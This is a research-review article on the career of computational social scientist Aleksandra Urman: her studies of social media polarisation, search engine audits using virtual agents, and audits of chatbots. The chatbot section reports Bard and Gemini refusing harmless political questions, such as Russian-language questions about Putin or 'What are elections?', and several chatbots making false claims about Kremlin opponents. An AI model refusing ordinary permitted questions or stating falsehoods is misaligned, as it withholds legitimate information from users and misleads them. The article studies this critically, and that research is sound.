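# Aleksandra Urman: career and research in computational social science

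## Education, university posts and doctoral research on social media audiences

Aleksandra Urman is a computational social scientist at the University of Zurich who studies politics and the media using large digital datasets and methods from computer science. Her early work measured political division among social media audiences. She later turned to algorithm audits, in which researchers test a deployed system from outside by giving it chosen inputs and analysing its outputs. She has audited search engines and chatbots, which run on large language models.

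Urman took a BA in Asian studies at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow and a master's degree in political science at Central European University in Budapest. She wrote her doctorate at the University of Bern's Institute of Communication and Media Studies, supervised by Silke Adam of Bern and Peter Van Aelst of the University of Antwerp. The faculty accepted her thesis, *Political polarisation on social media in different national contexts*, on 14 May 2020. That September she joined the Social Computing Group in the University of Zurich's Department of Informatics. The university says the group, led by Anikó Hannák, studies how digitisation affects people and society, especially where algorithms make decisions. Her university staff page still listed her as a postdoctoral researcher in May 2026, but a copy of her scholar profile gives her title as senior research associate. It is unclear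 which is current.

### Measuring a divided audience

When Urman began her doctorate, researchers disagreed about whether social media divide people politically. Some had found echo chambers, where users meet mostly views like their own, while others had found that users' wider contacts and the platforms' algorithms brought them news from the other side. Urman suspected that the two groups had studied different places and different people. Most of the studies that found strong division concerned the United States, and they tended to examine politicians' accounts, party supporters or political discussions. She asked whether polarisation varies between countries in how strong it is and which political divide it follows.

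Urman defines polarisation as the division of a population into two groups with opposed opinions, and fragmentation as division into several groups whose opinions need not oppose each other. Polarisation can be a process, in which opposition grows over time, or a state at one moment. She measures the state, so her figures cannot show whether any of these audiences was becoming more polarised.

Her three articles all rely on audience duplication, a method from media research that infers division from who follows what. Suppose a platform has 1,000 users and three news pages: A with 400 followers, B with 250 and C with 100. If people chose pages independently, 10 per cent of users (0.40 × 0.25), or 100 people, would follow both A and B. The researcher calculates this chance level for every pair of pages and links two pages only if their actual overlap is larger, with thicker links for larger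 overlaps. Suppose 160 people follow both A and B, 30 follow both B and C, and 15 follow both A and C. The chance levels are 100, 25 and 40, so A and B get a thick link, B and C get a thin one, and A and C are connected only through B.

The correction for chance matters because two very popular pages will share many followers even if their audiences have nothing particular in common. It also makes a missing link weaker evidence than it looks, since unlinked pages can still share followers, as A and C do in the example, with 15 in common. The network has no political labels, so the researcher has to judge what each page stands for, and Urman acknowledges that the results depend heavily on that judgement. She considers the lack of labels an advantage for her purpose, since she could let the groups emerge first and then look at what divided them.

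### Party followers on Twitter in 16 democracies

In her single-author article *Context matters*, Urman treated political parties as if they were media outlets. In September and October 2018, she downloaded the follower lists of parliamentary parties' Twitter accounts in 16 democracies. The samples ranged from about 17,000 people in Jamaica to 2.7 million in the United States. She drew one network per country, with a point for each party, and sorted the countries by the shape of their networks.

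| Category | Shape of the party network | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly integrated | Every pair of parties has a link | Denmark |
| Integrated | All parties connect, some only through others | Sweden, Switzerland, Germany |
| Mixed | Some parties stand apart but the major ones have links; or all connect but the major ones only indirectly | Uruguay, Japan, Spain |
| Polarised | Some parties stand apart and the major ones have no direct link | Italy, France, United Kingdom, Australia, Portugal, Austria |
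| Perfectly polarised | No links at all | United States, Jamaica, South Korea |

Some of the details do not match party politics. In Sweden, the other parties refused to work with the right-wing populist Sweden Democrats, yet that party shared followers with all of them except the Social Democrats. The German result was more expected, with the far-right AfD linked only to the conservative Bavarian CSU. In Britain, the Conservatives and Labour were not directly linked, but both were linked to the Liberal Democrats.

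All four countries in the two integrated categories have proportional elections and several parties. Urman suggests that electoral rules and party systems may shape online polarisation, but 16 countries are too few to test this statistically. Portugal and Austria also have proportional elections, yet she found them polarised. Austria's result may partly reflect the data, since two parties had no official account and she had to use their leaders' personal ones.

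A more serious problem affects the polarised end of the scale. Each country's sample consists of people who follow at least one of its parties, and where there are only two parties, this sampling method determines the result. Suppose 70 per cent of the sample follow one party and 60 per cent the other. Since everyone follows at least one, exactly 30 per cent must follow both, while the chance level is 42 per cent. In general, if the shares are *a* and *b*, the overlap is *a* + *b* − 1, which is below the chance level *ab* by (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) and so can never exceed it. The United States and Jamaica, with two parties each, would therefore have come out as perfectly polarised whatever their users did. With three or more parties, links become possible, so the other 14 results are informative. The British and Australian networks in particular still support a connection between two-party politics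 and divided followers. Better evidence for the American case comes from a study that Urman cites, in which Richard Fletcher and colleagues compared news audiences in 12 countries and found the United States the most polarised.

### News followers on Vkontakte in Russia and Ukraine

The Russian article grew out of a project from Urman's master's studies in Budapest. It is about Vkontakte, the most popular social network in Russia. In December 2017, 65 per cent of the country's social network users had a Vkontakte account, compared with 20 per cent for Facebook. Vkontakte numbers its accounts in order of registration, so Urman could take a true random sample. She drew 250,000 numbers below 460 million and kept the 55,344 accounts whose owners gave Russia as their country. She left out the newest 20 million accounts because many of them might have been bots from the 2018 presidential campaign.

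Only 8,144 of these users, or 14.7 per cent, followed any of 97 Russian media pages. She compiled the list of pages mostly from a ranking of the outlets that other media cite most. The figure measures subscriptions on one platform, not how many people see news. In a survey from the same year, 21 per cent of Russians said they got news from social media. Abandoned accounts would also lower the share, and the article does not describe any filter for them.

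Urman mapped users and pages together to see what the others followed, then ran a community detection algorithm, which splits a network into groups with many links inside them and few between them. Most of the six groups centred on topics such as humour, cars, cooking, school or horoscopes. One group, with 11.2 per cent of the points in the network, had a clear political leaning. It contained independent media such as Meduza and the television channel Dozhd (TV Rain), as well as the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. State media formed no such group. The state-controlled Channel One, for instance, was grouped with *Cosmopolitan* and pages on fashion and motherhood.

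She then applied audience duplication to the media pages alone. They fell into an independent and opposition group, a mostly state-owned or pro-government group, and an entertainment group. Russian news followers were thus divided politically by whether they supported or opposed the government rather than by left and right. The division was not total, as widely read titles such as *Forbes*, *Kommersant* and *Izvestia* were near the centre of the network and shared followers with both sides.

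Urman wrote the article on Ukraine with Mykola Makhortykh, a Bern colleague with whom she was also starting the first of their search engine audits. It was in press when she submitted the thesis and was published as Urman and Makhortykh (2021), *There can be only one truth*. They sampled 50,702 Vkontakte users who gave Ukraine as their country. The Ukrainian government had banned the platform in 2017, but about nine million people there still used it. Two coders classified the 4,195 pages that had more than 100 followers in the sample. About 95 per cent were entertainment pages. Only 112 were news pages, but around 30 per cent of users followed at least one. That is twice the Russian share, but the two figures are hard to compare because Urman counted followers of a fixed list of outlets in Russia, while the coders in Ukraine included any page above the follower threshold that carried news.

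The coders judged 63 of the news pages neutral, 36 pro-Ukrainian and 13 pro-Russian. Pro-Ukrainian pages had an average of 369 followers in the sample and pro-Russian pages 182, which fits poorly with the common view of Vkontakte as a channel for Russian propaganda in Ukraine. The two partisan camps were at opposite ends of the audience network, with established media and pages on subjects such as sport between them. Urman and Makhortykh conclude that partisan pages work as isolated echo chambers, but their totals suggest weaker isolation. Of 15,717 people who followed any news page, 11,105 followed a neutral one and 8,060 a pro-Ukrainian one. At least 3,448 must therefore have followed both, which is more than two in five of the pro-Ukrainian pages' followers. There is much better evidence that the opposing camps were separated from each other than that they were isolated from other news.

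They also examined who followed partisan pages, using the 5,001 news followers who had listed their age, gender, languages and region. Region was the strongest predictor. Compared with users in central Ukraine, those in the separatist-held parts of Donetsk and Luhansk had roughly five to six and a half times the odds of following a pro-Russian page and about a seventh of the odds of following a pro-Ukrainian page. People in western Ukraine were somewhat more likely than those in the centre to follow either kind. The researchers found this counterintuitive and left it for later work.

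For these models, the article reports a McFadden's R-squared of 0.89 for pro-Ukrainian pages and 0.63 for pro-Russian ones. This statistic measures how much a model improves on one with no predictors, and runs from 0 towards 1. The log-likelihoods and user counts in the same article give about 0.09 and 0.06, so both reported values probably have a misplaced decimal point. Where people live is associated with what they follow, but it is a poor guide to any one person's choices.

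### Why American findings may not travel

Urman's main conclusion is that researchers who find echo chambers among American users cannot tell whether the platform or the country's politics produced them, because the United States has two dominant parties and a deeply divided political class. She interprets her results using political parallelism, the idea of the media scholars Daniel Hallin and Paolo Mancini that media systems reflect national political divisions.

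In her Russian and Ukrainian cases, a researcher using the American left–right scale would probably conclude, wrongly, that there was little polarisation. No registered party in Russia opposed the regime. In Ukraine, party loyalty was so weak that Servant of the People, a party only months old, won the 2019 parliamentary election by a landslide. But when the dividing line differs between countries, researchers measure something different in each one. Urman accepts that levels of polarisation may then not be comparable at all, and leaves open whether anyone can build a common measure.

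Urman acknowledges broad limits to this work. None of the three articles analyses causes, so they cannot show whether social media deepen political division, soften it or only reflect it. She did not compare Vkontakte with Facebook or Twitter in the same country, although in Russia the Western platforms had traditionally drawn the more political users. The Twitter sample contains only people engaged enough to follow a party, so the 16 networks describe partisans rather than the general population. She chose this group because earlier researchers had found polarisation on Twitter only among such users. Some of them may also have lived abroad, which she did not check. Her argument against generalising from the United States still holds, since it requires only that countries differ, but her explanation of why they differ remains a hypothesis.

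### A conflicting result from Russia

Dokuka, Koltcov and colleagues at the Higher School of Economics studied Vkontakte at about the same time and came to nearly the opposite view, concluding that Russian news pages were closer to an "opinion crossroads" than to a set of echo chambers. Their paper, *Echo chambers vs opinion crossroads in news consumption on social media*, used 2017 data on 7.3 million users who followed, shared, liked or commented on the pages of twelve leading Russian media channels. For each pair of channels, they calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of users the two have in common divided by the number who use at least one of them. They also found only faint clusters. Modularity, which is near zero when a network has no more grouping than chance would produce, was between 0.08 and 0.14, compared with 0.41 in the Ukrainian news network.

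Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of outlets. Only one of the twelve channels, TV Rain, belonged to the opposition, so there could be no opposition cluster. Urman's list had more than a dozen opposition-leaning pages, and these did share followers with each other. The studies also measured overlap differently. Dokuka and colleagues kept every overlap, however small, so all twelve channels were linked to each other and any grouping was bound to look weak. Urman discarded overlaps at or below the chance level, which makes groups stand out. The Jaccard index is also sensitive to differences in audience size. TV Rain had about 374,000 followers and Channel One 1.56 million, so their index for followers could not have exceeded 0.24 even if every TV Rain follower had also followed Channel One.

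The samples matter less. A sample of seven million users gives a far more exact picture of twelve pages than 8,144 users give of 97 pages, but Urman's random sample allowed her to estimate how few Russians followed news there at all.

The two studies' findings are closer than their conclusions. The average Jaccard index was about 0.02, meaning that two channels shared, on average, about one in fifty of their combined users, a small overlap. Both studies also found that business media linked the opposition's audience to the rest. In one study the link was RBC, a business channel, and in the other it was *Forbes* and *Kommersant*. Neither study applied both measures to the same outlets, so it is unclear how much disagreement would remain if one did.

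## Search engine audits with Mykola Makhortykh

Follower networks show which sources people choose for themselves, but search engines also influence which sources people see. In February 2020, a few months before Bern accepted her thesis, Urman began to test this influence. She worked mostly with Makhortykh and with Roberto Ulloa of GESIS, a German institute for the social sciences. They wanted to find out whether people who enter the same search terms get the same political information and, if not, whether the differences come from the search engine, the person or chance.

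### How a virtual agent works

Search engines may adjust their results to a user's location, browsing history and time of search, which would make results collected from volunteers hard to compare. The team therefore used virtual agents, programs that imitate a person browsing. Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman (2021) describe the method most fully in *Scaling up Search Engine Audits*.

An agent is an ordinary Firefox or Chrome browser on a rented Amazon cloud machine, with two extensions installed. One extension (the bot) does the searching, and the other (the tracker) sends a copy of every page to a central server. In the 2021 version, a search runs like this:

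1. The researchers copy one machine many times, so that all agents have the same hardware and software, and place the copies in the regions they want to compare.
2. The bot deletes cookies, browsing history and other stored data, which leaves the engine no past activity to go on.
3. At the start of the next full minute, all the agents type their queries and press the search button together.
4. Each bot scrolls down and opens further pages until it has about 50 results, while the tracker saves the full code of each page.
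5. The bot clears the browser again, and the next search begins seven minutes after the last one.

The researchers then extract the links, remove the adverts and compare each agent's list with every other agent's, which makes 19,900 pairs for 200 agents.

Between February 2020 and May 2021, the team ran 15 such collections on up to eight engines, with as many as 720 agents at once. Yandex, the largest Russian search engine, blocks computers that send it many requests, and in October 2020 the team obtained only 5 per cent of the expected text results from it in Chrome and 1 per cent in Firefox. The researchers left Yandex out of their next two collections and later took only its first page of text and news results. The agents also imitate people only crudely. They follow a script and never linger over a result, so the collections would not capture any reaction an engine has to lingering.

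### Measuring how alike two lists are

In *The Matter of Chance*, Urman, Makhortykh and Ulloa (2021) compared search results using two measures. One is the Jaccard index, which Dokuka and colleagues had applied to Vkontakte followers. If one agent receives pages A, B, C and D, in that order, and another receives B, A, C and E, they share three of five distinct pages, so the index is 3/5, or 0.6. The index ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets.

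The Jaccard index ignores order. If the second agent had received A, B, C and E, the score would still be 0.6, although both agents would now have the same page at the top. Since people rarely look far down a list, the team added rank-biased overlap (RBO), which compares the lists at every depth:

RBO = (1 − *p*) × the sum, over all depths *d*, of *p*^(*d*−1) × *A*(*d*)

Here *A*(*d*) is the agreement between the top *d* results, and *p* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the top results get. In the example, the lists disagree completely at depth one (A against B) and agree completely at depth two, where both contain A and B. With *p* at 0.8, depth one has a weight of 0.2, so swapping the top two pages lowers the score by 0.2. With *p* at 0.95, the same swap lowers it by only 0.05. The team calculated the score with both values of *p*.

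### One day's searches in February 2020

Two articles are based on searches that 200 agents made from Frankfurt on 26 February 2020. The researchers divided the agents among Google, Bing, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo, Yandex and the Chinese engine Baidu, assigning about 33 to each.

Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2020), in *How search engines disseminate information about COVID-19*, compared search results for "coronavirus" in English, Russian and Chinese two weeks before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Results from most pairs of engines were less than 25 per cent similar on every measure. Only DuckDuckGo and Yahoo came close to sharing half their results. Health organisations supplied almost half of Bing's 20 most frequent English results but less than a quarter of Google's; Google favoured government websites. Yandex's top results included alternative media of doubtful reliability.

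*The Matter of Chance*, with Urman as first author, covers the US presidential primaries. The agents searched for "us elections", "donald trump", "joe biden" and "bernie sanders" six days before Super Tuesday, when the largest number of states vote. The team chose Frankfurt as the location because a single American one might have skewed the results towards one party's region, and it lacked the resources to use several. For "us elections", 115 of the 120 average similarity scores between different engines were below 0.35.

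Some engines treated the candidates differently. About 40 per cent of Yahoo's top 20 results for Sanders led to sites connected with his campaign, compared with 10 per cent for Biden and 5 per cent for Trump. Google linked to Trump's and Biden's campaign websites but not to Sanders's. The agents searched on only one day, so neither pattern is evidence of a lasting bias.

### Why identical agents point to chance

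Agents using the same engine also received different lists. Personalisation is a poor explanation, because it depends on differences between users, and these agents had the same software and location, searched at the same moment and had no history. The researchers ruled out the browser as a cause by comparing only agents that used the same one, either Chrome or Firefox. Urman and colleagues acknowledge that the machines still had different internet addresses, although all the addresses came from the same range.

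They call the remaining variation randomisation. An engine may be testing different rankings to see which one users prefer, sometimes placing less prominent sources near the top, or updating its results so often that simultaneous searches return different versions. The agents' searches don't show which of these explanations is right. Results varied more for the coronavirus query than for "us elections", and Makhortykh and colleagues suggest that engines experiment more when a topic is new.

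Results varied much more on some engines than on others. In estimates from the supplement to *The Matter of Chance*, the average Jaccard index for the top ten "us elections" results in Chrome was about 0.93 on Google, 0.62 on Yandex and 0.51 on DuckDuckGo. One different page in ten lowers the index to 0.82, so most pairs of Google agents probably saw the same ten pages. Their order still varied, with an RBO of about 0.77 at *p* = 0.95. For this query, chance affected which pages appeared in the top ten much less on Google than on DuckDuckGo, and Google had nearly 90 per cent of the American market.

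Makhortykh and colleagues considered randomisation dangerous in an emergency because it makes access to reliable information a matter of luck. They asked whether search engines should suspend it at such times and proposed letting users opt out, though they accepted that it can bring people a wider range of sources. Their evidence for the danger is incomplete because they did not check whether some agents received worse information than others on the same engine. They instead classified the 20 pages that each engine returned most often, which shows how engines differ in quality.

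The finding matters most for how researchers design audits. If an agent in Ohio and an agent in California get lists that differ by a tenth, but the lists of two agents in Ohio differ by just as much, location does not explain the difference. Earlier studies of personalisation had used a single control agent or none, and Urman and colleagues doubted that one was enough to measure the noise.

### Conspiracy theories

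Two different lists may be equally good, so the researchers next compared the content of the pages. Urman, Makhortykh and colleagues (2021), in *Where the Earth is flat and 9/11 is an inside job*, tested six queries on Google, Bing, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. "Flat earth", "new world order" and "qanon" are the names of conspiracy theories. "9/11", "illuminati" and "george soros" are subjects of conspiracy theories, and someone who searches for them may come across one by accident.

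Agents searched from California, Ohio and London, with 60 in each place in March 2021 and 30 in each that May. The first pages of results contained 375 different links. Two coders read every linked page and decided whether it argued for a conspiracy theory, argued against one, mentioned one without taking a side, or mentioned none. They also noted the type of source.

Google returned no results promoting a conspiracy theory except for a small share of those for "new world order" in the two American locations in May. Google was also the only engine that never linked to a website dedicated to conspiracy theories. Yandex had the highest share of promoting pages. On Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, between a quarter and a half of the results for "flat earth" and "illuminati" promoted the theory, as did up to a quarter for "qanon". On Yahoo, the share for "9/11" was sometimes close to half. Location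 and month made little difference.

Google differed from its rivals mainly in returning more pages that did not mention conspiracy theories. For most queries, it did not return more pages debunking them. Urman and colleagues attribute the difference to Google's efforts against misinformation. The audit did not test that explanation, though Google's guidelines for the people who rate its results do discuss 9/11 theories. Yahoo and DuckDuckGo take some of their results from Bing, so the comparison includes fewer independent engines than it seems to. Yandex blocked so many agents that the audit has no results from it for some queries.

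Google also stood out in news search in *Googling the Big Lie* (de León, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2024), which used 360 agents to search for the false claim that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. Urman was the third of four authors. Google favoured articles that explained in detail why the claim was wrong. On DuckDuckGo and Bing, a large share of articles supported the claim or failed to debunk it, depending on the location. The researchers had expected insider phrases such as "sharpie marker ballots Arizona" to return more articles supporting the claim, but most of those articles came from broad queries such as "voter fraud 2020".

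### Smart Voting in Russia

In September 2021, Urman again studied the divide between Russia's government and opposition, which she had earlier mapped on Vkontakte, this time through an audit. Smart Voting, a project by Alexei Navalny and his associates, had a website and app that showed voters which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling United Russia party.

On 3 September, two weeks before the parliamentary election, a Moscow court ordered Google and Yandex to stop using the name "Smart Voting" as a keyword in search results. The order was an interim measure in a trademark case over the name, which a company called Woolintertrade had registered in July. Yandex said it was unclear what the court wanted it to do. The two engines had about equal shares of the Russian market.

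In *A story of (non)compliance, bias, and conspiracies*, Makhortykh, Urman and Wijermars (2022) tested what happened next. From 10 to 20 September, their agents searched for the phrase in Russian, usually four times a day. Each search used a clean Firefox browser and connected through St Petersburg so that the engines would treat it as coming from Russia. The agents collected 731 links to 119 different pages, and two coders classified them.

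Both engines went on showing results, so neither obeyed the order as written. What they showed was very different:

| | Google | Yandex |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the Navalny team's Smart Voting sites | Throughout, including the main site that the authorities had blocked | Once, on 13 September |
| Neutral pages | About half | About half |
| Other pages | Almost all in favour of Smart Voting | More against it than in favour |
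| Blogs | A few | 20 to 40 per cent of links, often anonymous and pro-Kremlin |

Yandex also gave more prominence to conspiratorial claims, such as that Smart Voting was a Pentagon project, but they appeared in Google's results too. On 11 September, 16 per cent of Google's links led to pages that promoted a conspiratorial claim.

Makhortykh and colleagues see Yandex's selective removal as a less visible form of censorship that favoured the Kremlin. They also mention a simpler explanation, which is that Russian law required search engines to drop links to blacklisted websites, including the Smart Voting site. This could explain the missing sites and, since those sites all supported Smart Voting, part of the difference in stance. The audit cannot show how much of the remaining difference came from political pressure and how much from Yandex's ordinary ranking.

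The paper cites both of Urman's Vkontakte studies as evidence of a divided online public and warns that the two engines may keep their users in separate information bubbles. The results are consistent with that concern, but they come from one query during an election, and the paper has no data on who used which engine or whether people used both.

### The sexualisation of women

For *Foreign beauties want to meet you* (2022), Urman and Makhortykh combined 242 national, ethnic, regional and religious terms with seven words such as "women", "men" and "girls". On nine days in July and August 2020, they sent the resulting 1,694 queries to Google through servers in the United States and Ireland, using simple scripts instead of browser agents. More than 80 per cent of the queries that regularly attracted adverts referred to women or girls, and over 90 per cent of the adverts led to dating or "mail-order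 bride" websites. "Ukrainian females" attracted the most, about seven per search. In Google's unpaid results, words such as "sexy" and "gorgeous" were more closely associated with women, but "erotic" and "porn" with men. Urman and Makhortykh could not determine whether Google reflected stereotypes already on the web or made them stronger. *Representativeness and face-ism* (Ulloa, Richter and colleagues, 2022), from a companion project, looked for gender bias in image results on four search engines. Urman was fourth of five authors.

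### From scripted queries to real searches

The agents type only what researchers tell them to, so the audits cannot show how many people search for "flat earth", how they word the question, which link they click or what they come to believe. Urman and her co-authors often cite an experiment by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson in which the order of search results shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20 per cent or more, but their own audits did not measure effects on users. Most people also have a browsing history, so their results may differ from those of an agent that has none.

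The audits also cannot show why a search engine ranked its results as it did. The team carried out impact audits, which examine a system's outputs, rather than functionality audits, which examine how it produces them. The main audits describe search engines in 2020 and 2021, before Google began placing AI-written summaries above its results, and their figures do not show what the same queries would return now.

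In a separate study, *You are how (and where) you search?*, Urman and Makhortykh used web browsing records to examine people's real searches. Makhortykh and colleagues collected only the first page of results for the Smart Voting study because, citing that work, they noted that people overwhelmingly look at and click on that page.

A newer dataset covers what people search for. Google's Trending Now page lists queries that are suddenly more popular than the company forecast, but it goes back only seven days. For *GoogleTrendArchive*, Urman, Hannák and Baumann (2026) saved the page daily and released the records from 28 November 2024 to 3 January 2026. The archive holds 7.6 million trend episodes from 125 countries. Each entry gives the place, the start and end times, a rough search volume and the different wordings people used.

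The researchers manually classified the top 50 trends of 2025 in 20 countries. Sport made up 50 to 80 per cent of them in most countries, and politics was a small part nearly everywhere. In Ukraine, air raid alerts and power cuts were prominent. "ChatGPT" was the only search that trended in all 125 countries.

Google does not disclose how it groups related queries in the archive. In Russia and South Korea, local engines are more popular than Google, so Urman and colleagues recommend adding data from those engines where possible. The archive does not show what anyone clicked, but it could help auditors choose queries. For the conspiracy theory audit, the researchers chose queries by discussion among themselves. An auditor could now pick wordings that many people have typed, although a topic that people search for at a steady rate might never appear in the archive.

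## Audits of chatbots and AI-written search answers

Search engines list pages written by other people, but chatbots write their own answers or decline to, so an auditor has to check whether a chatbot answered and whether the answer was true. Urman, again working with Makhortykh, began testing chatbots in 2023 on Russian politics and the war in Ukraine, subjects they knew from Vkontakte and the Smart Voting audit. They were especially interested in guardrails, which developers add to prevent harm by making a chatbot refuse or alter certain answers. Guardrails can also withhold political information, and users usually cannot tell why an answer is missing.

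### Questions about Vladimir Putin

In *The silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) compared the chatbots ChatGPT from OpenAI, Bing Chat from Microsoft and Bard from Google. They examined whether guardrails led the chatbots to withhold information that the Russian government considers harmful, and whether the chatbots made false claims, particularly about the government's opponents. They circulated a first version of the study in 2023. The published article covers ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, as well as Gemini, which replaced Bard.

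The researchers asked chatbots about Putin, the Russian opposition, and American and Ukrainian politicians, and compared answers in English, Russian and Ukrainian. They included the other politicians because a chatbot that refuses to discuss Putin might refuse to discuss any politician. If it answers questions about Navalny but not about Putin, a general ban on politics is unlikely to explain the refusal. A ban on Putin as a subject is also unlikely if the chatbot discusses him in English but not in Russian.

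Bard consistently refused to answer questions in Russian about Putin, even when Google Search returned the relevant information, so a shortage of information online cannot explain the refusals. The refusals were also broadly in line with censorship guidelines that, according to leaks connected with Yandex, came from the Russian authorities. Urman and Makhortykh later tested Gemini and found that it restricted political information more widely than Google had officially confirmed.

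Bard was also more likely than the other chatbots to make false claims about opponents of the Russian government, such as Navalny or the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Comparing Bard's errors about Navalny with its errors about Putin instead would be misleading, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss Putin cannot say anything false about him.

Across the chatbots, questions in Russian and Ukrainian produced false information more often than questions in English. GPT-4 and GPT-4o made fewer errors, but still made more in Russian and Ukrainian than in English. Models usually learn from far more English text, which can explain this gap even without guardrails.

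Chance also affects chatbots' answers, as it does search results. Makhortykh, Sydorova, Baghumyan and colleagues (2024) tested Perplexity, Bard and Bing Chat on Russian disinformation about the war in *Stochastic lies*, a study Urman did not co-author. The answers varied so much that users could encounter false information at random. A single refusal or error is therefore weak evidence, but chance is unlikely to explain refusals as consistent as Bard's.

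### Possible causes of the refusals

The comparisons are good evidence that Bard handled Russian-language questions about Putin unusually. The cause is harder to establish because the researchers could see only the answers.

Google may simply have blocked whole subjects it considered sensitive. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Bard would not answer any question about Israel or Palestine, even harmless ones, according to VentureBeat's *Google Bard AI appears to be censoring Israel-Palestine prompt responses*. *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* (2024) reports that Gemini would not even answer "What are elections?" during tests for the 2024 European elections. Both cases suggest that Google sometimes chose to give no answer rather than risk a bad one, whether or not a government objected to the subject. A general block does not by itself explain why refusals were so consistent for one politician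 in one language, though Google could have set its filters separately for each language.

A model can also pick up censorship from its training text. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) found signs of censorship in every model tested with Chinese questions, and the answers were more opinionated in Traditional Chinese than in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. Text written under Russian censorship could have a similar effect without anyone at Google adding a rule about Putin. This would explain evasive or one-sided answers more easily than consistent refusals.

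The third possibility is a deliberate rule, which best explains the match with the leaked guidelines. But the subjects that the Kremlin wants to control would overlap heavily with those that a cautious company would consider risky, and both would include Putin. The leaks also need to be interpreted with care. Yandex's leaked source code contained an instruction to leave images of Putin out of the results for certain search terms, but Meduza's *A window into Yandex's censorship* (2023) found it difficult to determine whether such parts of the code were still in effect.

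There is direct evidence of why Yandex's own chatbot avoids answering. *Russian Chatbots Slammed for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (The Moscow Times, 2024) reports that Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's head of AI development, said avoiding an answer was the best option for the time being, because a bad one would probably have led to a ban. There is no comparable statement from Google to explain the Bard results, so Russian pressure on Google remains a hypothesis.

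### Telling one kind of refusal from another

The wording of a refusal can at least narrow down the mechanism. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, analysed 14 model set-ups from the United States, Europe, Israel, China and Russia. The models had answered the request "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages they supported. Of 156,486 responses, 3.3 per cent were refusals, which the researchers divided into three kinds:

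| Refusal | How the researchers recognised it | Likely mechanism | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The system returned a moderation error and no answer | A filter outside the model | Gemini, DeepSeek |
| Canned | The same text appeared in reply to different questions | A filter outside the model | GigaChat, YandexGPT, rarely Baidu's Wenxiaoyan |
| Generated | Another language model judged the reply to be a refusal | The model's own training | All, most often YandexGPT, Qwen and Mistral |

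The two Russian companies' models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often when asked in Russian and about people born in Russia. Many of their refusals were canned, which suggests that the companies had added filters. This fits Kraynov's explanation.

The results for Gemini are the most relevant to Bard. Noels and colleagues had data from Gemini with its adjustable safety filters off, and they collected new answers with the filters at their default setting. At the default setting, Gemini refused more often than any other Western model, which is good evidence that Google's filters can cause refusals on political subjects. The comparison is imperfect because the list of models gives a different Gemini version for each setting.

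The filtered Gemini also refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. A filter designed to protect the Kremlin would be unlikely to produce that pattern. But this result does not contradict the findings on Bard, because Gemini was newer, the figures are averages over many people, and Ukrainian was not among the languages tested.

Counting refusals also has problems. When asked about Michael Collins, Gemini answered that the name could refer to an Irish revolutionary or an American astronaut, and the judging model recorded this as a refusal. Some other models answered only that they did not know the person. Noels and colleagues say intent is often impossible to assess, and they use "censorship" for outputs that may not be deliberate.

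Models can also withhold information without refusing to answer. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model left out praise or an accusation that at least 80 per cent of the models had mentioned. Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese politicians but often left out such points, so an auditor who counted only refusals would have considered it fairly open. Most of the models are Western, so the measure may exaggerate omissions by non-Western models. Models that give short answers also tend to score worse.

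### Newer chatbots and the war in Ukraine

All three companies whose chatbots Urman and her co-authors tested in 2023 and 2024 have since changed the underlying models. Bard has also been renamed Gemini, and Bing Chat is now Copilot. The findings therefore do not show how the current versions would answer.

In January 2026, Policy Genome published a small test of how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Yandex's Alice answered seven questions about Russian propaganda, such as whether the Bucha massacre was staged. Euronews (2026) reported that Alice refused to answer in English. Alice also overwrote a correct answer, which suggests that a filter acted after the model had written its reply.

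The four American chatbots were 86 to 95 per cent accurate and endorsed no propaganda, according to figures in The Kyiv Independent that appear to come from the same test. Some of them gave evasive answers about who had provoked the war. DeepSeek's answers changed when the questions were in Russian. With only seven questions, one answer changes a model's accuracy in a given language by 14 percentage points, so the ranking of the American chatbots is not very informative. The test covered well-known false stories and did not repeat the comparison of politicians, so good results on Bucha are no evidence that Gemini now answers Russian questions about Putin.

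A broader concern remains with newer models. Meta's Oversight Board tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI and found them significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. The board, too, left open whether companies had intended this, in the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*

### Chatbots as fact-checkers

Urman was also the last of six authors on *In generative AI we trust* (Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether ChatGPT and Bing Chat could recognise false information. The study used 25 statements about COVID-19, Russia's aggression against Ukraine, the Holocaust, climate change and LGBTQ+ debates. Each topic had three false statements (one of them a conspiracy theory), one true statement and one "borderline" statement that was partly true but misleading.

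The researchers presented each statement in English, Russian and Ukrainian. They either gave no source or attributed it to American officials, Russian officials, American social media users or Russian social media users. This made 375 prompts (25 × 3 × 5). Each prompt included definitions and asked whether the statement was true, false or borderline, whether it was a conspiracy theory, and whether it was misinformation or disinformation.

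On average across the languages, ChatGPT's verdicts matched the researchers' labels in 72 per cent of cases, and Bing Chat's in 67 per cent. Kuznetsova and colleagues consider this a sign of high potential. But 15 of the 25 statements were false, so a program that answered "false" every time would have scored 60 per cent.

Some of the labels are also open to argument, so the percentages are better read as agreement with the researchers than as accuracy. The researchers classified "Even those who have the second dose of vaccine die from the COVID-19" as borderline because it misleads, though it is literally true of some people. They classified the claim that Ukraine's Euromaidan protests caused Russia's annexation of Crimea as false, although a chatbot might reasonably take "caused" to mean only that one event led to the other.

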